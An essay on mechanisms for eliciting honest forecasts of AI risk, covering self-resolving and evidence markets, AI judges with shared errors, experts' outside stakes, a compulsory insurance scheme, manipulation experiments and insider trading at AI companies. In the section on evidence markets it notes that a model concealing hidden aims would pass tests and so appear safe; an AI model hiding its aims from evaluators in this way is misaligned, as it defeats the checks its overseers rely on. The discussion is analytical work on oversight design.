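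Forecasters can earn more from a drift like this than from honest reporting. If their real evidence would leave the final estimate at 70%, honest reporting earns them only $8.2 in total. Honest reporting earns more when the evidence is strong, up to $69.3 if it settles the question, so experts have the strongest incentive to coordinate when their evidence is weakest.

The drift is fragile because any member of the group can take the rest of the money by jumping straight to 90%, so the forecasters would have to trust each other or agree on side payments. The single jump is more stable. Once the estimate is at 90% and everyone expects it to stay there, an expert who honestly reports 30% loses $79.4. The zero reward therefore removes most of the incentive to start an uninformative equilibrium, but it does not protect someone who tries to break one.

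An organiser with enough trusted experts can put them last, which would make a false drift unprofitable. Scoring every forecast against the same final report also prevents a worse problem. If the market instead scored each forecast against the one an even number of places later, forecasters could alternate between 0% and 100%. Each forecast would then correct the one before it and match the one it was scored against, and the formula would give an infinite payment.

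### What laboratory markets have found

Srinivasan and colleagues call for empirical tests of their design but report none. The closest experiments use a simpler rule, under which the market closes at a time set in advance but kept secret from traders, who then receive its closing price. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, set out the obvious worry that a market with no outcome could easily become like the stock market as John Maynard Keynes described it, a beauty contest in which people try to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be.

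They predict that it usually won't, because the question is the only thing that all the traders see, so they will expect each other to answer it at face value. Share prices are an encouraging precedent. No final event ever reveals a share's correct value, yet traders respond to news about a company's business because they expect others to do so.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams tested whether a prediction market can settle on its own closing price instead of an observed outcome. Their participants were four students in Canterbury and two professionals in Melbourne. Half of the markets paid out on real outcomes and half on their own closing prices, but they were otherwise identical. Trading was very similar in both kinds, though six people are far too few to support a statistical conclusion. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams knew of only one earlier experiment, whose results were confidential for national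 security reasons.

A later experiment, reported in Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving Information Markets*, gives better support. Prices in matched pairs of markets moved together much more than prices in random pairs. The two kinds of market were also about equally accurate on average, which is promising for questions people are content to take at face value. The experiment did not test the random stopping, the flat fees or the cross-entropy payments. Traders in a market on AI catastrophe would also have something besides the question to coordinate on, such as the median from a famous survey.

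*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a version for experts who do not know how their evidence fits together. Everyone starts with the same amount of play money and can share evidence by chat. At the end, a random draw decides the winning side, with yes winning at a probability equal to the final price, and participants receive real rewards in proportion to their play money. If the final price is 80%, a yes contract is worth 80 cents on average, as in the design above, but it pays either $1 or nothing. The paper argues that participants can easily settle into sharing what they know and trading as if the true answer would decide the winning side. The argument is theoretical and only partly formal. Chat would help experts notice that they had all read the same paper, but it would also help them agree on a false price.

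### Paying for evidence as well as beliefs

Hossain and colleagues propose evidence markets, which can settle using material that anyone can inspect. Their main example is a market on which AI model is better at a given task. Traders bet on the models and also submit test questions with answers. Each test question counts in favour of every model that answers it correctly.

The market closes after a fixed number of questions, such as 200. It does not simply declare the model with the higher score the winner. It draws the winner at random, with better odds for higher scores. If models A and B answer shares a and b of the questions correctly, the probability that A wins is

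1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)/τ)),

where τ, called the temperature, sets how random the draw is. Randomness limits what a trader can gain by hiding evidence that hurts her bet. The next table assumes that A answers 60% of the questions correctly and B 50%, and that one trader holds 10 of the 200 questions.

| Temperature τ | Chance that A wins | Most that she can change her expected odds by withholding questions |
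|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99.3% | No useful limit |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 25 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 55.0% | 5 percentage points |

This produces the approximate honesty guarantee. For any small sum, the organiser can choose a temperature high enough that nobody gains more than that sum by hiding evidence or misreporting a belief. But at a high temperature the price is close to 50% even when A is plainly better, because traders are forecasting the draw. Hossain and colleagues reply that an organiser can ignore the price and read the scores directly. The betting then mainly pays for a good set of test questions.

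The payments come from a logarithmic market scoring rule in which b falls as good evidence accumulates. If the price is 50% and a trader submits questions that lower b from 100 to 90, she earns 10 × ln 2, or $6.93, whichever model wins, even if she leaves the price alone. At a price of 90%, the same evidence would earn her $3.25 on average, so evidence earns the most when the price is 50%. The organiser's maximum loss is still $69.3, as if b had stayed at 100. But a trader who spots an error late earns less for fixing it, because b is lower by then.

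Under the suggested measure of quality, a question has no value if both models answer it correctly or both get it wrong. Traders therefore have good reason to look for questions that only one model answers correctly, but such questions may not represent the task. The honesty guarantee also covers only whether traders hide evidence they already have. Someone who has bet on model A could write fifty fair, original questions of a kind that A handles well. Hossain and colleagues leave the cost of producing evidence to future work, and until someone extends the theory to cover it, we can conclude little from the guarantee about traders who can produce evidence to suit their bets.

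This format suits some AI safety questions, such as which of two models more often refuses to help with a cyberattack. It does not suit questions about whether a model has hidden aims, because a model that concealed its aims well would pass the tests, and each pass would count as evidence that it had none.

### Who judges the evidence?

Somebody must reject test questions that are irrelevant, wrong or copied. Hossain and colleagues considered paying other participants to do this through peer prediction, but a participant with a bet on A would want to approve only the evidence that favours A. They cite a 2017 study by Freeman and co-authors, which found that keeping such judges honest requires paying them more and raising trading costs.

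Hossain and colleagues use an AI model as the judge instead. The model accepts or rejects each submission and gives its reasons. Participants can then bid for the right to challenge the decision by putting money at risk, and the winning bidder writes a counter-argument. The judge decides again using the whole record. The challenger gets the money back with a small reward if the challenge succeeds, and loses it otherwise. This process should catch careless mistakes, but it is much less likely to catch a bias, because the same model decides the appeal. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is a single point of failure. When the question is which AI model is better, the judge may even be from the same family as one of the models being compared.

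Other designs use several judges. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, studies groups of AI agents that decide how a market came out. Science Markets requires three models to agree. A rule like this gives less protection if the models make the same mistakes. If each of three models is wrong about 10% of yes-or-no questions, they will all agree on the wrong answer to 0.1% of questions if their errors are independent, but to 10% if they are always wrong on the same questions.

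| How the errors arise | All three agree on the right answer | All three agree on a wrong answer | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 72.9% | 0.1% | 27.0% |
| Half from a source that misleads all three | 80.8% | 5.0% | 14.2% |

Shared errors make a wrong unanimous verdict fifty times as common as independent errors would. They also make the models agree more often, so an organiser who compared systems by their rate of agreement would prefer the one with shared errors, which is worse. Models trained on much the same text and searching the same web pages are unlikely to err independently.

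A human panel can question witnesses and see confidential test results, but it costs more and its members may have careers at stake. Graefe and Weinhardt settled a long-term market using the prices in a separate market of experts, which similarly shortens the wait. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams object that an organiser who already knows who the experts are has less need for the first market, whose purpose is to discover who is well informed.

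With any judge, human or AI, the price also becomes a forecast of the verdict, just as the expert panel's question about rapid AI progress became a forecast of votes. If traders expect the judge to miss most cases of hidden aims and raise few false alarms, the price will be well below the probability they assign to hidden aims. If the judge is an AI model that anyone can use, traders can ask it the question before betting. Unless they bring evidence that changes the judge's opinion, the price will then move towards its current opinion, which the ministry could have had without a market.

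## What happens when respondents gain from a particular answer?

A respondent has an outside stake if she gains or loses from the answer itself, apart from anything the scheme pays her. Many of the people who know most about AI risk have at least one such stake, and the same stake can push an estimate up or down.

| Outside stake | A reason to report a low risk | A reason to report a high risk |
|---|---|---|
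| Shares in an AI developer | A safety scare could lower the share price | Danger suggests power, which may attract investors |
| Regulation of the employer | Rules would cost the company money | Rules would cost smaller rivals more |
| Research funding | The researcher's own safety method seems to work | The problem seems to need more research |
| Reputation for a published view | She has published a low estimate | She has published a high one |

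The answer that benefits a respondent can also depend on the audience. Anthropic has filed for a public share sale, and according to the newsletter thezvi, the company's message to investors differs from its other rhetoric. An employee with shares may have reason to describe a model as powerful to customers and harmless to a regulator.

Experts who have published an estimate have an incentive to report something close to it. Suppose a researcher is known for an estimate of 20% but now believes 8%. If she is penalised equally for moving away from either figure, and both penalties grow with the square of the distance, her best report is 14%.

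Stakes can also change what people sincerely believe. No payment for honesty corrects that, because the respondent is already being honest.

### How far a stake moves the report

Suppose an expert believes the probability is p and reports q. She receives a quadratic (Brier) score worth s dollars per unit, and she loses g dollars outside the scheme for each unit by which her reported probability rises, where a unit is 100 percentage points. Her expected total loss is

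s·p(1 − p) + s(q − p)² + gq.

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives the best report:

q = p − g/(2s).

If this is negative, she reports zero. If she gains from a higher estimate, g is negative and she overstates by the same formula.

Suppose an expert believes the probability is 5% and her score is worth $1,000. If g is $80, she gains only 80 cents elsewhere for each percentage point she takes off her report, but she will still report 1%. Lowering her report by those four points costs her $1.60 in expected score and earns her $3.20 elsewhere.

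The bias is the same number of percentage points whatever the respondent believes, so it distorts small probabilities most, relative to their size. A four-point reduction barely changes an estimate of 50% but removes most of an estimate of 5%. Under a logarithmic score, the bias shrinks as the probability approaches zero, because the best report satisfies q = p − (g/s)q(1 − q).

| True belief | Best report, quadratic score | Best report, logarithmic score |
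|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 46.0% | 48.0% |

Both columns use s = $1,000 and g = $80. The logarithmic score distorts the small estimate much less, but it puts more money at risk. If the event happens, the expert who reported 4.6% owes about $3,070, while nobody can owe more than $1,000 under the quadratic score.

### Paying the expert for what the decision costs her

The formula assumes that each extra percentage point in the estimate costs the expert the same amount. Often, though, she cares only whether the estimate is above or below a threshold. Suppose a ministry will license a model if an expert puts the risk of a serious accident below 10%, and a licence would add $50,000 to the value of her shares. Even with a quadratic score worth up to $1 million, she does best to report just under 10% if she believes the risk is anywhere from 10% to about 32%.

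*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) shows how to remove this incentive. In Boutilier's example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall owned by the forecaster's relative. The mayor should pay the forecaster by a proper scoring rule and subtract whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. In the licensing case, the ministry would deduct $50,000 from the expert's pay if it granted the licence. She would then gain nothing from the licence, so only the score would influence her report. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal for such an expert has this form.

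She may still prefer to say nothing and hope that the ministry grants the licence anyway. To be sure of her cooperation, the ministry has to leave her at least as well off as she would be under the decision she likes best. In effect, it must pay her $50,000 when it refuses the licence. The ministry might be able to afford this for one employee, but not for a company with billions of dollars at stake. Boutilier concludes that a decision-maker should look for experts who share its interests, who have little at stake, or whom it can compel to take part.

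The ministry also has to know the size of the expert's stake. If it knows what each decision is worth to her only to within a range of $10,000, she can gain up to $20,000 by misreporting. The maximum gain falls to $10,000 if the ministry always uses the same point in the range, such as the middle. With the $1 million quadratic score, she could move her report by up to 14 percentage points in the first case and 10 in the second.

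Boutilier points out that an expert is most tempted to misreport near the threshold between two decisions, where the decision-maker loses least from choosing wrongly. This is less reassuring for rare disasters, because ten percentage points is a large distance from a threshold of 10%. Keeping the threshold secret would weaken the expert's incentive to misreport, but she could still guess it.

### A compulsory insurance scheme priced by experts

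Trout proposes to set insurance fees by asking the companies that would pay them. He argues that a developer cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. A government could promise to cover the damage and charge the developer in advance.

1. Any developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power must join and pay a fee for each training run.
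2. A government agency estimates how much harm various disasters would do.
3. At regular intervals, such as every year, the agency asks experts how likely each disaster is for a model of a given size. The experts include the developers, and the Bayesian truth serum (BTS) determines their rewards.
4. The answers fix the scale of fees until the next survey. A developer that did not take part in the last survey may not train a new frontier model.
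5. The fees help to pay for safety research.

Trout compares his scheme with the American one for nuclear power, where fees depended on a plant's maximum output. Once operators had designed a plant, they could not lower its fees by taking more care. Under Trout's scheme, a developer would pay less if it convinced the experts that it had reduced a risk. He expects developers to reveal what their private information implies about the risk without exposing the information itself, and he thinks a survey would cost less than inspections.

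He recommends quadratic financing for the research money, in which developers choose projects and the government tops up their contributions. Under the standard formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project receives $16 million. If one developer gives $4 million, the project receives only that $4 million, so a company could profit by posing as four developers.

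Collecting fees in advance is a strength because it can make a developer more careful even though, as Trout acknowledges, neither a government nor a company could pay compensation after human extinction.

But the developers want low estimates. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 million and the fee equals the expected damage, so the fee rises by $1 million for each percentage point of estimated probability. A developer supplies one of fifty equally weighted estimates. Raising its own estimate from 0 to 1 would raise its fee by $100 million divided by 50, so g is $2 million. If the agency could use a quadratic score, the bias would be as follows.

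| Value of the quadratic score (s) | Understatement |
|---|---|
| $1 million | Up to 100 percentage points |
| $10 million | Up to 10 percentage points |
| $100 million | 1 percentage point |

To hold the bias to one point, the score must be worth $100 million, as much as the disaster itself would cost. Under these assumptions, the two amounts are equal for a disaster of any size, so a $100 billion accident would require a score worth $100 billion. Reporting one point too low saves the developer only $20,000 in the $100 million case, because it lowers the average by a fiftieth of a point. That change would hardly matter if only one developer did it, but if five of the fifty respondents were developers and all of them reported zero instead of 5%, the average would fall from 5% to 4.5%.

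### Do Trout's safeguards work?

Trout suggests making the BTS payments large enough to outweigh the developer's saving. The amounts differ from those in the table, which assumed a quadratic score. Suppose the agency offers two answers, counts "high risk" as 20% and "low risk" as 5%, and averages the responses. A developer that answers "low" when it believes "high" lowers the average by 0.3 percentage points and saves $300,000. Helen, the researcher with worrying evidence, expected an honest answer to score about 0.3 more than a false one. A developer with her beliefs would therefore need to be paid at least $1 million per unit of score to stay honest.

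Trout cites Weaver and Prelec's experiments as support for BTS. In those experiments, BTS paid six times as much per unit of score as a false claim earned. Matching that ratio here would require $1.8 million per unit. Even at $1 million per unit, a professor with a score of −0.16 would owe $160,000. Few independent experts would accept that risk without a very large fee, which the agency would have to pay to all of them.

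Trout's alternative is to ignore a developer's estimate when calculating its own fee. This works like Boutilier's deduction, because it removes exactly what the developer would have gained by lowering its own fee. But the estimate still affects other developers' fees. Trout calls the result a prisoner's dilemma, in which developers would all pay less if they coordinated on low estimates, but each does better by raising its competitors' fees.

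The incentive to overstate can be as strong as the incentive it replaces. Suppose five developers take part, and each one's estimate has a weight of 1/50 in the other four fees. Raising an estimate by one point costs the rivals $80,000 in total. If the developer gains 25 cents in extra business for every dollar its rivals lose, it gains $20,000 for each point it adds, the same stake as before but in the opposite direction. With a quadratic score worth $100 million, it would report one point too high. The agency can calculate what the rivals pay, but it cannot easily observe how much the developer gains from their payments. A large company might gain the most from high fees if those fees kept new competitors out.

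This safeguard also doesn't remove the interests that developers share. High estimates might lead to stricter laws or lower share prices across the industry. Developers could overstate or understate the risk, depending on which interest is stronger, and the agency couldn't tell from their answers which they had done.

Trout would also make sure that most respondents are independent experts. This largely preserves the experts' incentive to answer honestly. Suppose a fifth of respondents are developers who always answer "low", and everyone knows this and still predicts the results honestly. Helen's advantage from an honest answer falls only from 0.30 to 0.26. But the results are still biased. If 40% of respondents believe the risk is high, only 32% will say so. The agency could give the developers' answers less weight, but it would then lose some of the private information it invited them to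 provide.

Independent experts may be hard to find. A professor may have a grant from an AI developer, a former student on its staff or a published estimate to defend. Even an independent majority does not help if its members disagree about how many others are lying, because the Bayesian Truth Serum depends on how they predict one another's answers.

To deter collusion, Trout recommends heavy fines, along with modest rewards for whistleblowers. If the five developers agreed to lower their estimates by five points, each would save $400,000 even though the agency ignored that developer's own estimate. If the agency detected one agreement in ten, the fine would have to exceed $4 million per developer. Companies that take part in the same survey every year may also learn to keep their estimates low without discussing it, so a whistleblower would have nothing to reveal.

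Finally, Trout would bar participants from polling experts shortly before the survey, because a recent poll can remove the incentive to answer honestly. The ban would not stop newspapers or universities from publishing polls. The scheme's own survey is a bigger problem, because if the fee scale is public, developers and experts can work out last year's average estimate from it and use that as their prediction this year. The agency could ask new questions each time, but fees for the same disasters would then be harder to compare.

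Trout says that the existing studies are consistent with the theory but that BTS needs more tests. The most useful test would pay some participants for lowering a collective estimate and others for raising it, with the agency's safeguards in place. Weaver and Prelec's experiments do not show how companies would behave when their answers affect one another's costs.

### Surveys of a developer's own staff

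Some AI developers already ask people with a stake in the answer for judgements about safety, without paying them for honesty. They survey their own staff to help judge whether a new model can automate research, and report the result in the model's system card, which describes its tests. A positive answer can matter a great deal if the company has promised stricter safeguards for a model with that ability.

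In the bias formula, s is zero, so only the employee's conscience and professional pride discourage her from misreporting, even when the stake is small. Suppose she owns $2 million of shares, a delay to the model would lower their value by 1%, and there is a one-in-twenty chance that her answer decides the matter. A "no" is then worth $1,000 to her on average. She may still answer honestly, and many researchers would gladly give up $1,000 to prevent a serious mistake, but the survey provides no evidence of whether she would.

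An employee asked whether her company's model can do research may also have a stake in answering "yes". Investors may pay more for a company whose model has this ability, and an engineer who helped to build the model may overrate it. Staff know the model better than outsiders do, so excluding them would waste information. But readers of the system card cannot correct for staff bias without knowing its direction.

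How the company handles the answers can add bias even if every employee is sincere. Suppose five of twenty employees say the model can replace a junior researcher, fifteen say it can't, and a fifth of each group misunderstood the question. If managers follow up only with those who said "yes", one person changes her answer and the number of "yes" answers falls to four. If they follow up with everyone, three people also change from "no" to "yes", and the number rises to seven.

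A better survey would have an outside organisation collect the answers anonymously and ask everyone the same follow-up questions. It could also ask employees for predictions that can be checked, such as the probability that the model will complete each of forty research tasks. The organisation would then run ten of the tasks, chosen at random, and pay employees according to a proper scoring rule. Outside researchers with the same access to the model could answer too. If employees gave lower probabilities than the outside researchers and were less accurate, their stake in the answer would be a plausible reason. The tasks would still be only a proxy for automating research, and the organisation should choose them because a company could pick easy or hard ones to suit itself.

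### Can a trader afford to move a market's price?

A person with a stake in a decision can influence it by trading in a market that informs it. Before the 1999 state election in Berlin, a political party emailed its members encouraging them to buy its contracts on an election market. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, reports that the party hoped to influence voters and that the price moved only temporarily. An AI developer could similarly bet that its model won't cause an accident, to make the model look safe.

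Hanson's market maker pays the logarithmic score, so its liquidity parameter b replaces s in the bias formula. In a market with a $1 million subsidy, b is about 1.44 million. Suppose a developer believes that an accident has a 20% chance, and gains $1 million for each percentage point the price has fallen when a minister reads it. If nobody trades after the developer, its best strategy is to push the price down to about 0.3%. It expects to lose about $1 million on the trade and gain nearly $20 million from the minister seeing a lower price. Even a large subsidy therefore doesn't prevent manipulation unless other traders correct the price before the minister reads it.

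Other traders may also take a trader's stake into account when they interpret her trade. Suppose Petra sells monitoring software for AI systems and earns an extra $1.50 for each additional point in the final price of an accident contract. She has seen a test result. The probability of an accident is 60% if the result is worrying and 20% if it is reassuring. Quentin trades after her and moves the price to the probability he infers from her trade. The liquidity parameter b is 100.

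If Petra has seen a reassuring result but moves the price to 60%, she expects to earn about $33 less from her trade than she would by being honest. But she gains $60 from the higher final price if Quentin believes her, so he should not trust a move to 60%. He can trust a move to 73%, because faking a worrying result would then cost her $61, which is more than she could gain. If the result really is worrying, moving to 73% instead of 60% costs her only about $4, so she overshoots. Quentin believes her and moves the price back to 60%.

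Chen and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists in many cases when everyone knows about the stake. They compare the trader with the stake to a job applicant who pays for education partly to prove her ability to employers. In other equilibria, the trader makes the same trade whatever she knows, so her information is lost.

The costly signal fails if Quentin does not know whether Petra has a stake. A trader with no stake would stop at 60% after a worrying result, and Petra could make the same trade after a reassuring result. Chen and colleagues show that when traders are unsure whether such a stake exists, and it could be large enough, no equilibrium reveals everything they know. A rule requiring traders to disclose their shareholdings could therefore improve a market's price, even without changing their stakes.

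The stake can also come from a second market. Dimitrov and Sami, whose work Chen and colleagues summarise, study a trader who trades in one market, lets another person trade in a second market on a related event, and then trades there herself. Suppose both markets open at 30%, she believes the probability is 10%, and b is 100 in the first market and 1,000 in the second. She expects to lose $25 by falsely raising the first price to 50%. If the other person believes her and raises the second price to 50%, she expects to earn $368 by correcting it. Honest trading would have earned her $12. Someone could use a thin market on AI risk in this way to mislead traders in a thicker one.

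### Experiments on manipulation

A manipulator who moves the price away from the truth gives other traders a chance to profit. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a theoretical model in which this attracts informed traders and can make the price more accurate on average. The model assumes that other traders are uncertain which price the manipulator wants, and that the extra profit gives people a reason to become informed.

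Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested the idea in a laboratory in 2006. Traders bought and sold an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of them knew one amount that it would not pay, and the rest knew the other, so together they had enough information to identify the right one. In some sessions, half the traders also received a bonus that rose with the median trading price. The traders with the bonus tried to push prices up, but the others were willing to sell to them at lower prices, and prices were no less accurate overall. The other traders knew that manipulators were present and that they would try to raise prices.

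A later experiment by Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), reported in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, gave manipulators far more power. Eight traders bought and sold an asset worth either 100 or nothing, and each received a hint that was right two times in three. Observers watched the trading and bet on the asset's value. Most rounds of one session also included a manipulator who knew the true value and held a third of all the money in the market. The manipulator's pay depended only on how much the observers bet on the wrong answer, so trading losses did not reduce it.

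Without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the value implied by all the hints was 0.69 in one session and 0.59 in another. In the session with manipulators, it was 0.02. Prices in that session carried almost no information, although Deck and colleagues found that the standing offers to buy and sell remained informative. They ran only one session of each kind, with different traders, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They also chose a design that favoured the manipulators, but that design may be realistic for AI, where a developer could easily have more money than everyone else in a small market and treat its losses as a lobbying expense.

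The largest field experiment took place on Manifold, where traders bet play money that they could convert into charitable donations. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) studied 817 markets, many of them on AI, with an average of 27 traders each. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly chose whether to raise each market's price by five points, lower it by five points or leave it alone. They skipped any market where moving the price would have cost more than 200 units of the currency, worth $2 in donations.

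The trades opened a ten-point gap between the average prices of the raised and lowered markets. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after thirty days and 5.6 after sixty, so other traders had undone less than half of a change that cost at most $2 per market. The next table shows how much of the gap had closed after a week in different kinds of market.

| Markets | Share of the gap closed after a week |
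|---|---|
| All | 25% |
| Fewer traders than the median | 17% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% |
| Top quarter by number of traders | 37% |
| No matching question on Metaculus | 23% |
| Matching question on Metaculus | 47% |

The differences by number of traders and by presence on Metaculus both fall slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these features at random, so popular markets may have recovered faster for other reasons. But the pattern matches their model, in which cautious traders with limited money bet only part of what it would take to restore the old price, and some treat the new price as information and change their own estimates. An outside forecast gives them less reason to change their estimates.

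A follow-up moved prices by four points in 110 markets that used a currency worth real money, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices recovered somewhat faster, but they stayed higher in the markets where they had been raised than in those where they had been lowered on every day of the main six-day comparison.

Differences in traders' attention and money explain much of the gap between these results and those of the 2006 experiment. In that experiment, all the traders were watching one market and had money ready to bet against a manipulator. On Manifold, many of a market's 27 traders had probably stopped checking it. Deck and colleagues' traders were watching, but a single manipulator had half as much money as all eight of them combined. A market resists manipulation when enough informed people are paying attention and can together outbid anyone who wants a false price.

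High trading volume alone does not guarantee that a market will recover from manipulation. Rasooly and Rozzi expect, but have not tested, that a five-point change would last longer in a market where moving the price takes a lot of money, because other traders would need more money to reverse it and might assume that such a large trade reflected real knowledge. Their experiment also left out questions that would resolve after 2025, which they suspect are easier to manipulate. Many questions about AI safety resolve after that date.

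A government that uses a thin market on AI risk should therefore expect even a cheap manipulation to last for weeks. It could make manipulation more expensive by averaging the price over a month instead of reading it on a single day, and it could compare the average with forecasts made elsewhere. It would also have to decide how much to trust the price without knowing whether anyone had manipulated it. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which managers made too little use of prices when manipulators were present, and in which suspicion of manipulation led to worse decisions even when nobody had interfered.

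## What happens when traders know the outcome in advance or can change it?

A trader who moves a price only to sway opinion usually loses money, but one who already knows or can decide how a question will resolve can make money at almost no risk. Many employees of AI companies are in this position. They know release dates and test results weeks before the public does, and some of them set the dates and run the tests.

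### Insider trading at AI companies

In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. OpenAI did not reveal the employee's name or details of the trades, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes the WIRED report.

Polymarket's ledger is public, but it records trades under wallet addresses instead of names. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, searched it for suspicious bets on OpenAI and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets, dating back to March 2023, based on each account's age, its trading history and the size of the bet. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched a web browser, thirteen wallets with no earlier trades bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman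 as chief executive, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return, made more than $16,000 and never traded from it again.

These flags do not prove insider trading. A new account that wins one large bet may belong to an insider or a lucky outsider, and a search of thousands of accounts will find both. The thirteen wallets might belong to one person, or to several people who had seen the same rumour. OpenAI has not described its former employee's trades, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them are among the 77 positions.

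Other cases look similar. In December 2025, several Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, as Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. In May 2026, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, with making more than $1.2 million by betting on Google's list of the year's most popular searches before it was published. CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading* quotes a Google spokesperson saying that he found the data with a tool available to all employees. If so, every employee was a potential insider. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that his lawyers asked the court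 in September to dismiss the charges.

### What companies and American law forbid

*Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reports that few of the more than 100 companies, banks and other firms Semafor asked had rules that mentioned prediction markets. Some have since added such rules. OpenAI's policy now explicitly bans bets based on confidential information. AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026) describes a restriction that Apple disclosed in November.

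American law on prediction markets is more permissive than the law on shares. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, relies mainly on Rule 180.1, a ban on fraud and deception. Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026) explains that the rule does not forbid trading on private information as such. In general, a trader breaks it only by deceptively obtaining or using confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. An employee who bets on her employer's secret release date probably breaches such a duty, but the company may not if it places the same bet, since it owes itself no duty of confidence.

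The CFTC has already used the rule against Gabriel Perez, a White House teleprompter operator. It found that he had read President Trump's speeches in advance and made $107,539 on Kalshi by betting on which words they would contain. He agreed to give up the profit, pay a $65,000 penalty and stop trading for three years. De Silva (2026), in *CFTC Trading Rule Can't Police Prediction Markets Yet*, doubts that a rule modelled on securities law is ready to police prediction markets.

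Kalshi's own rules go further and ban anyone from trading on an event if they have access to important private information about it or can influence it. According to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026), Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and says it passed that number in the first quarter of 2026.

The federal rules are still changing. On 23 November 2026, the CFTC adopted permanent data-reporting rules for many event contracts (CNA, *CFTC finalises permanent data-reporting rules for event contracts*). Some of the requirements will not apply until at least July 2027 (National Law Review, *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule*). The same day, Jarvis (2026) reported in *CFTC's Prediction Market Plan Under White House Review* that the CFTC had sent the White House a final rule on its wider oversight of these markets. On 3 December, the CFTC proposed further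 rules on marketing and incentive programmes (Jarvis and Keely, 2026, *CFTC Proposes Prediction Market Incentive, Marketing Rules*). The data-reporting rules may help investigators find insiders, but they do not change which trades are illegal.

### Do insiders make a market better or worse?

Insiders add information to the price when they trade. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has praised his site for creating a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market" (quoted in Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*). He has a point if the only aim is an accurate price today, because an insider who knows that a model will come out on Friday will keep buying until the price is close to 100%.

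An insider's profit comes from other traders' losses. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a developer releases a model by a set date. The chance is 30% on the public evidence, and Stefan, a market maker, offers to buy contracts at 29 cents and sell them at 31. Rosa works for the developer and knows the model will be released in time. She buys 1,000 contracts from Stefan for $310 and collects $1,000, so he loses $690. He earns about one cent per contract from people who know no more than he does, so he must trade about 69,000 contracts with them to recover the loss.

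Stefan can protect himself by widening the gap between his prices. The table shows the prices at which he breaks even if some traders know the answer and the rest buy or sell at random.

| Share of traders who know the answer | Stefan buys at | Stefan sells at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 cents | 30.0 cents |
| 1% | 29.6 cents | 30.4 cents |
| 10% | 26.0 cents | 34.4 cents |
| 50% | 12.5 cents | 56.3 cents |

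When one trader in ten is an insider, an amateur loses an average of 4.4 cents each time she buys. If half of the amateurs quit, insiders make up 18% of the remaining traders, and Stefan has to move his prices to 22.9 and 38.2 cents, which drives out more amateurs. The no-trade theorem describes the extreme case, in which traders are so suspicious of what the other side knows that nobody trades.

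A sponsored market can survive this because the sponsor's money replaces Stefan's. Under Hanson's rule with b set to 100, Rosa earns about $119 by raising the price from 30% to 99%, and the sponsor gets an accurate forecast. Whether the forecast is worth the money depends on the question. Trades from the thirteen wallets revealed a browser at most 40 hours before OpenAI announced it. Months of warning about a safety problem that a developer was hiding would be worth far more.

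Betting is a poor way to reveal a safety problem. An employee who finds that a model helps with cyberattacks can buy contracts on a serious incident for 5 cents each, as long as nobody else has heard about it. This gives her a financial reason to keep quiet until she has finished buying, when she might otherwise have warned a manager the same day. Her colleagues also have a financial reason to look through files they don't need to see. When her trade moves the price, other people learn that someone is worried, but not why, and they can't tell her trade from a manipulator's. A confidential report to a regulator would include the evidence.

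Banning insiders also has a drawback, because the people who test a model for a developer know the most about its flaws. Kalshi's rule appears to bar nearly all of them from trading contracts on those flaws, so the price would reflect the opinions of people who have never seen the test results.

### Betting on an outcome you control

Former congressman George Santos bet on Kalshi about whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address. The CFTC found that he also made misleading public statements to move the price. According to Legal 500, he agreed to give up $17,570 in profit and pay a penalty of about the same amount.

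An AI engineer could do something similar by delaying a release for a day, and an auditor could do so by changing a few test questions. A trader willing to do serious harm could cause an incident. The profit depends on the price before the trade. The next table uses Hanson's market maker with b set to 100.

| Price of the event | Largest profit from making it happen | Largest profit from preventing it |
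|---|---|---|
| 50% | $69 | $69 |
| 5% | $300 | $5 |
| 1% | $461 | $1 |

A basic drawback of using markets to forecast rare disasters is that traders can earn far more by causing an unlikely incident than by preventing it, because nearly everyone already expects it not to happen. An order book has the same imbalance. Spending $950 on yes contracts at 5 cents earns a profit of $18,050 if the event happens, while spending the same amount on no contracts at 95 cents earns $50 if it doesn't.

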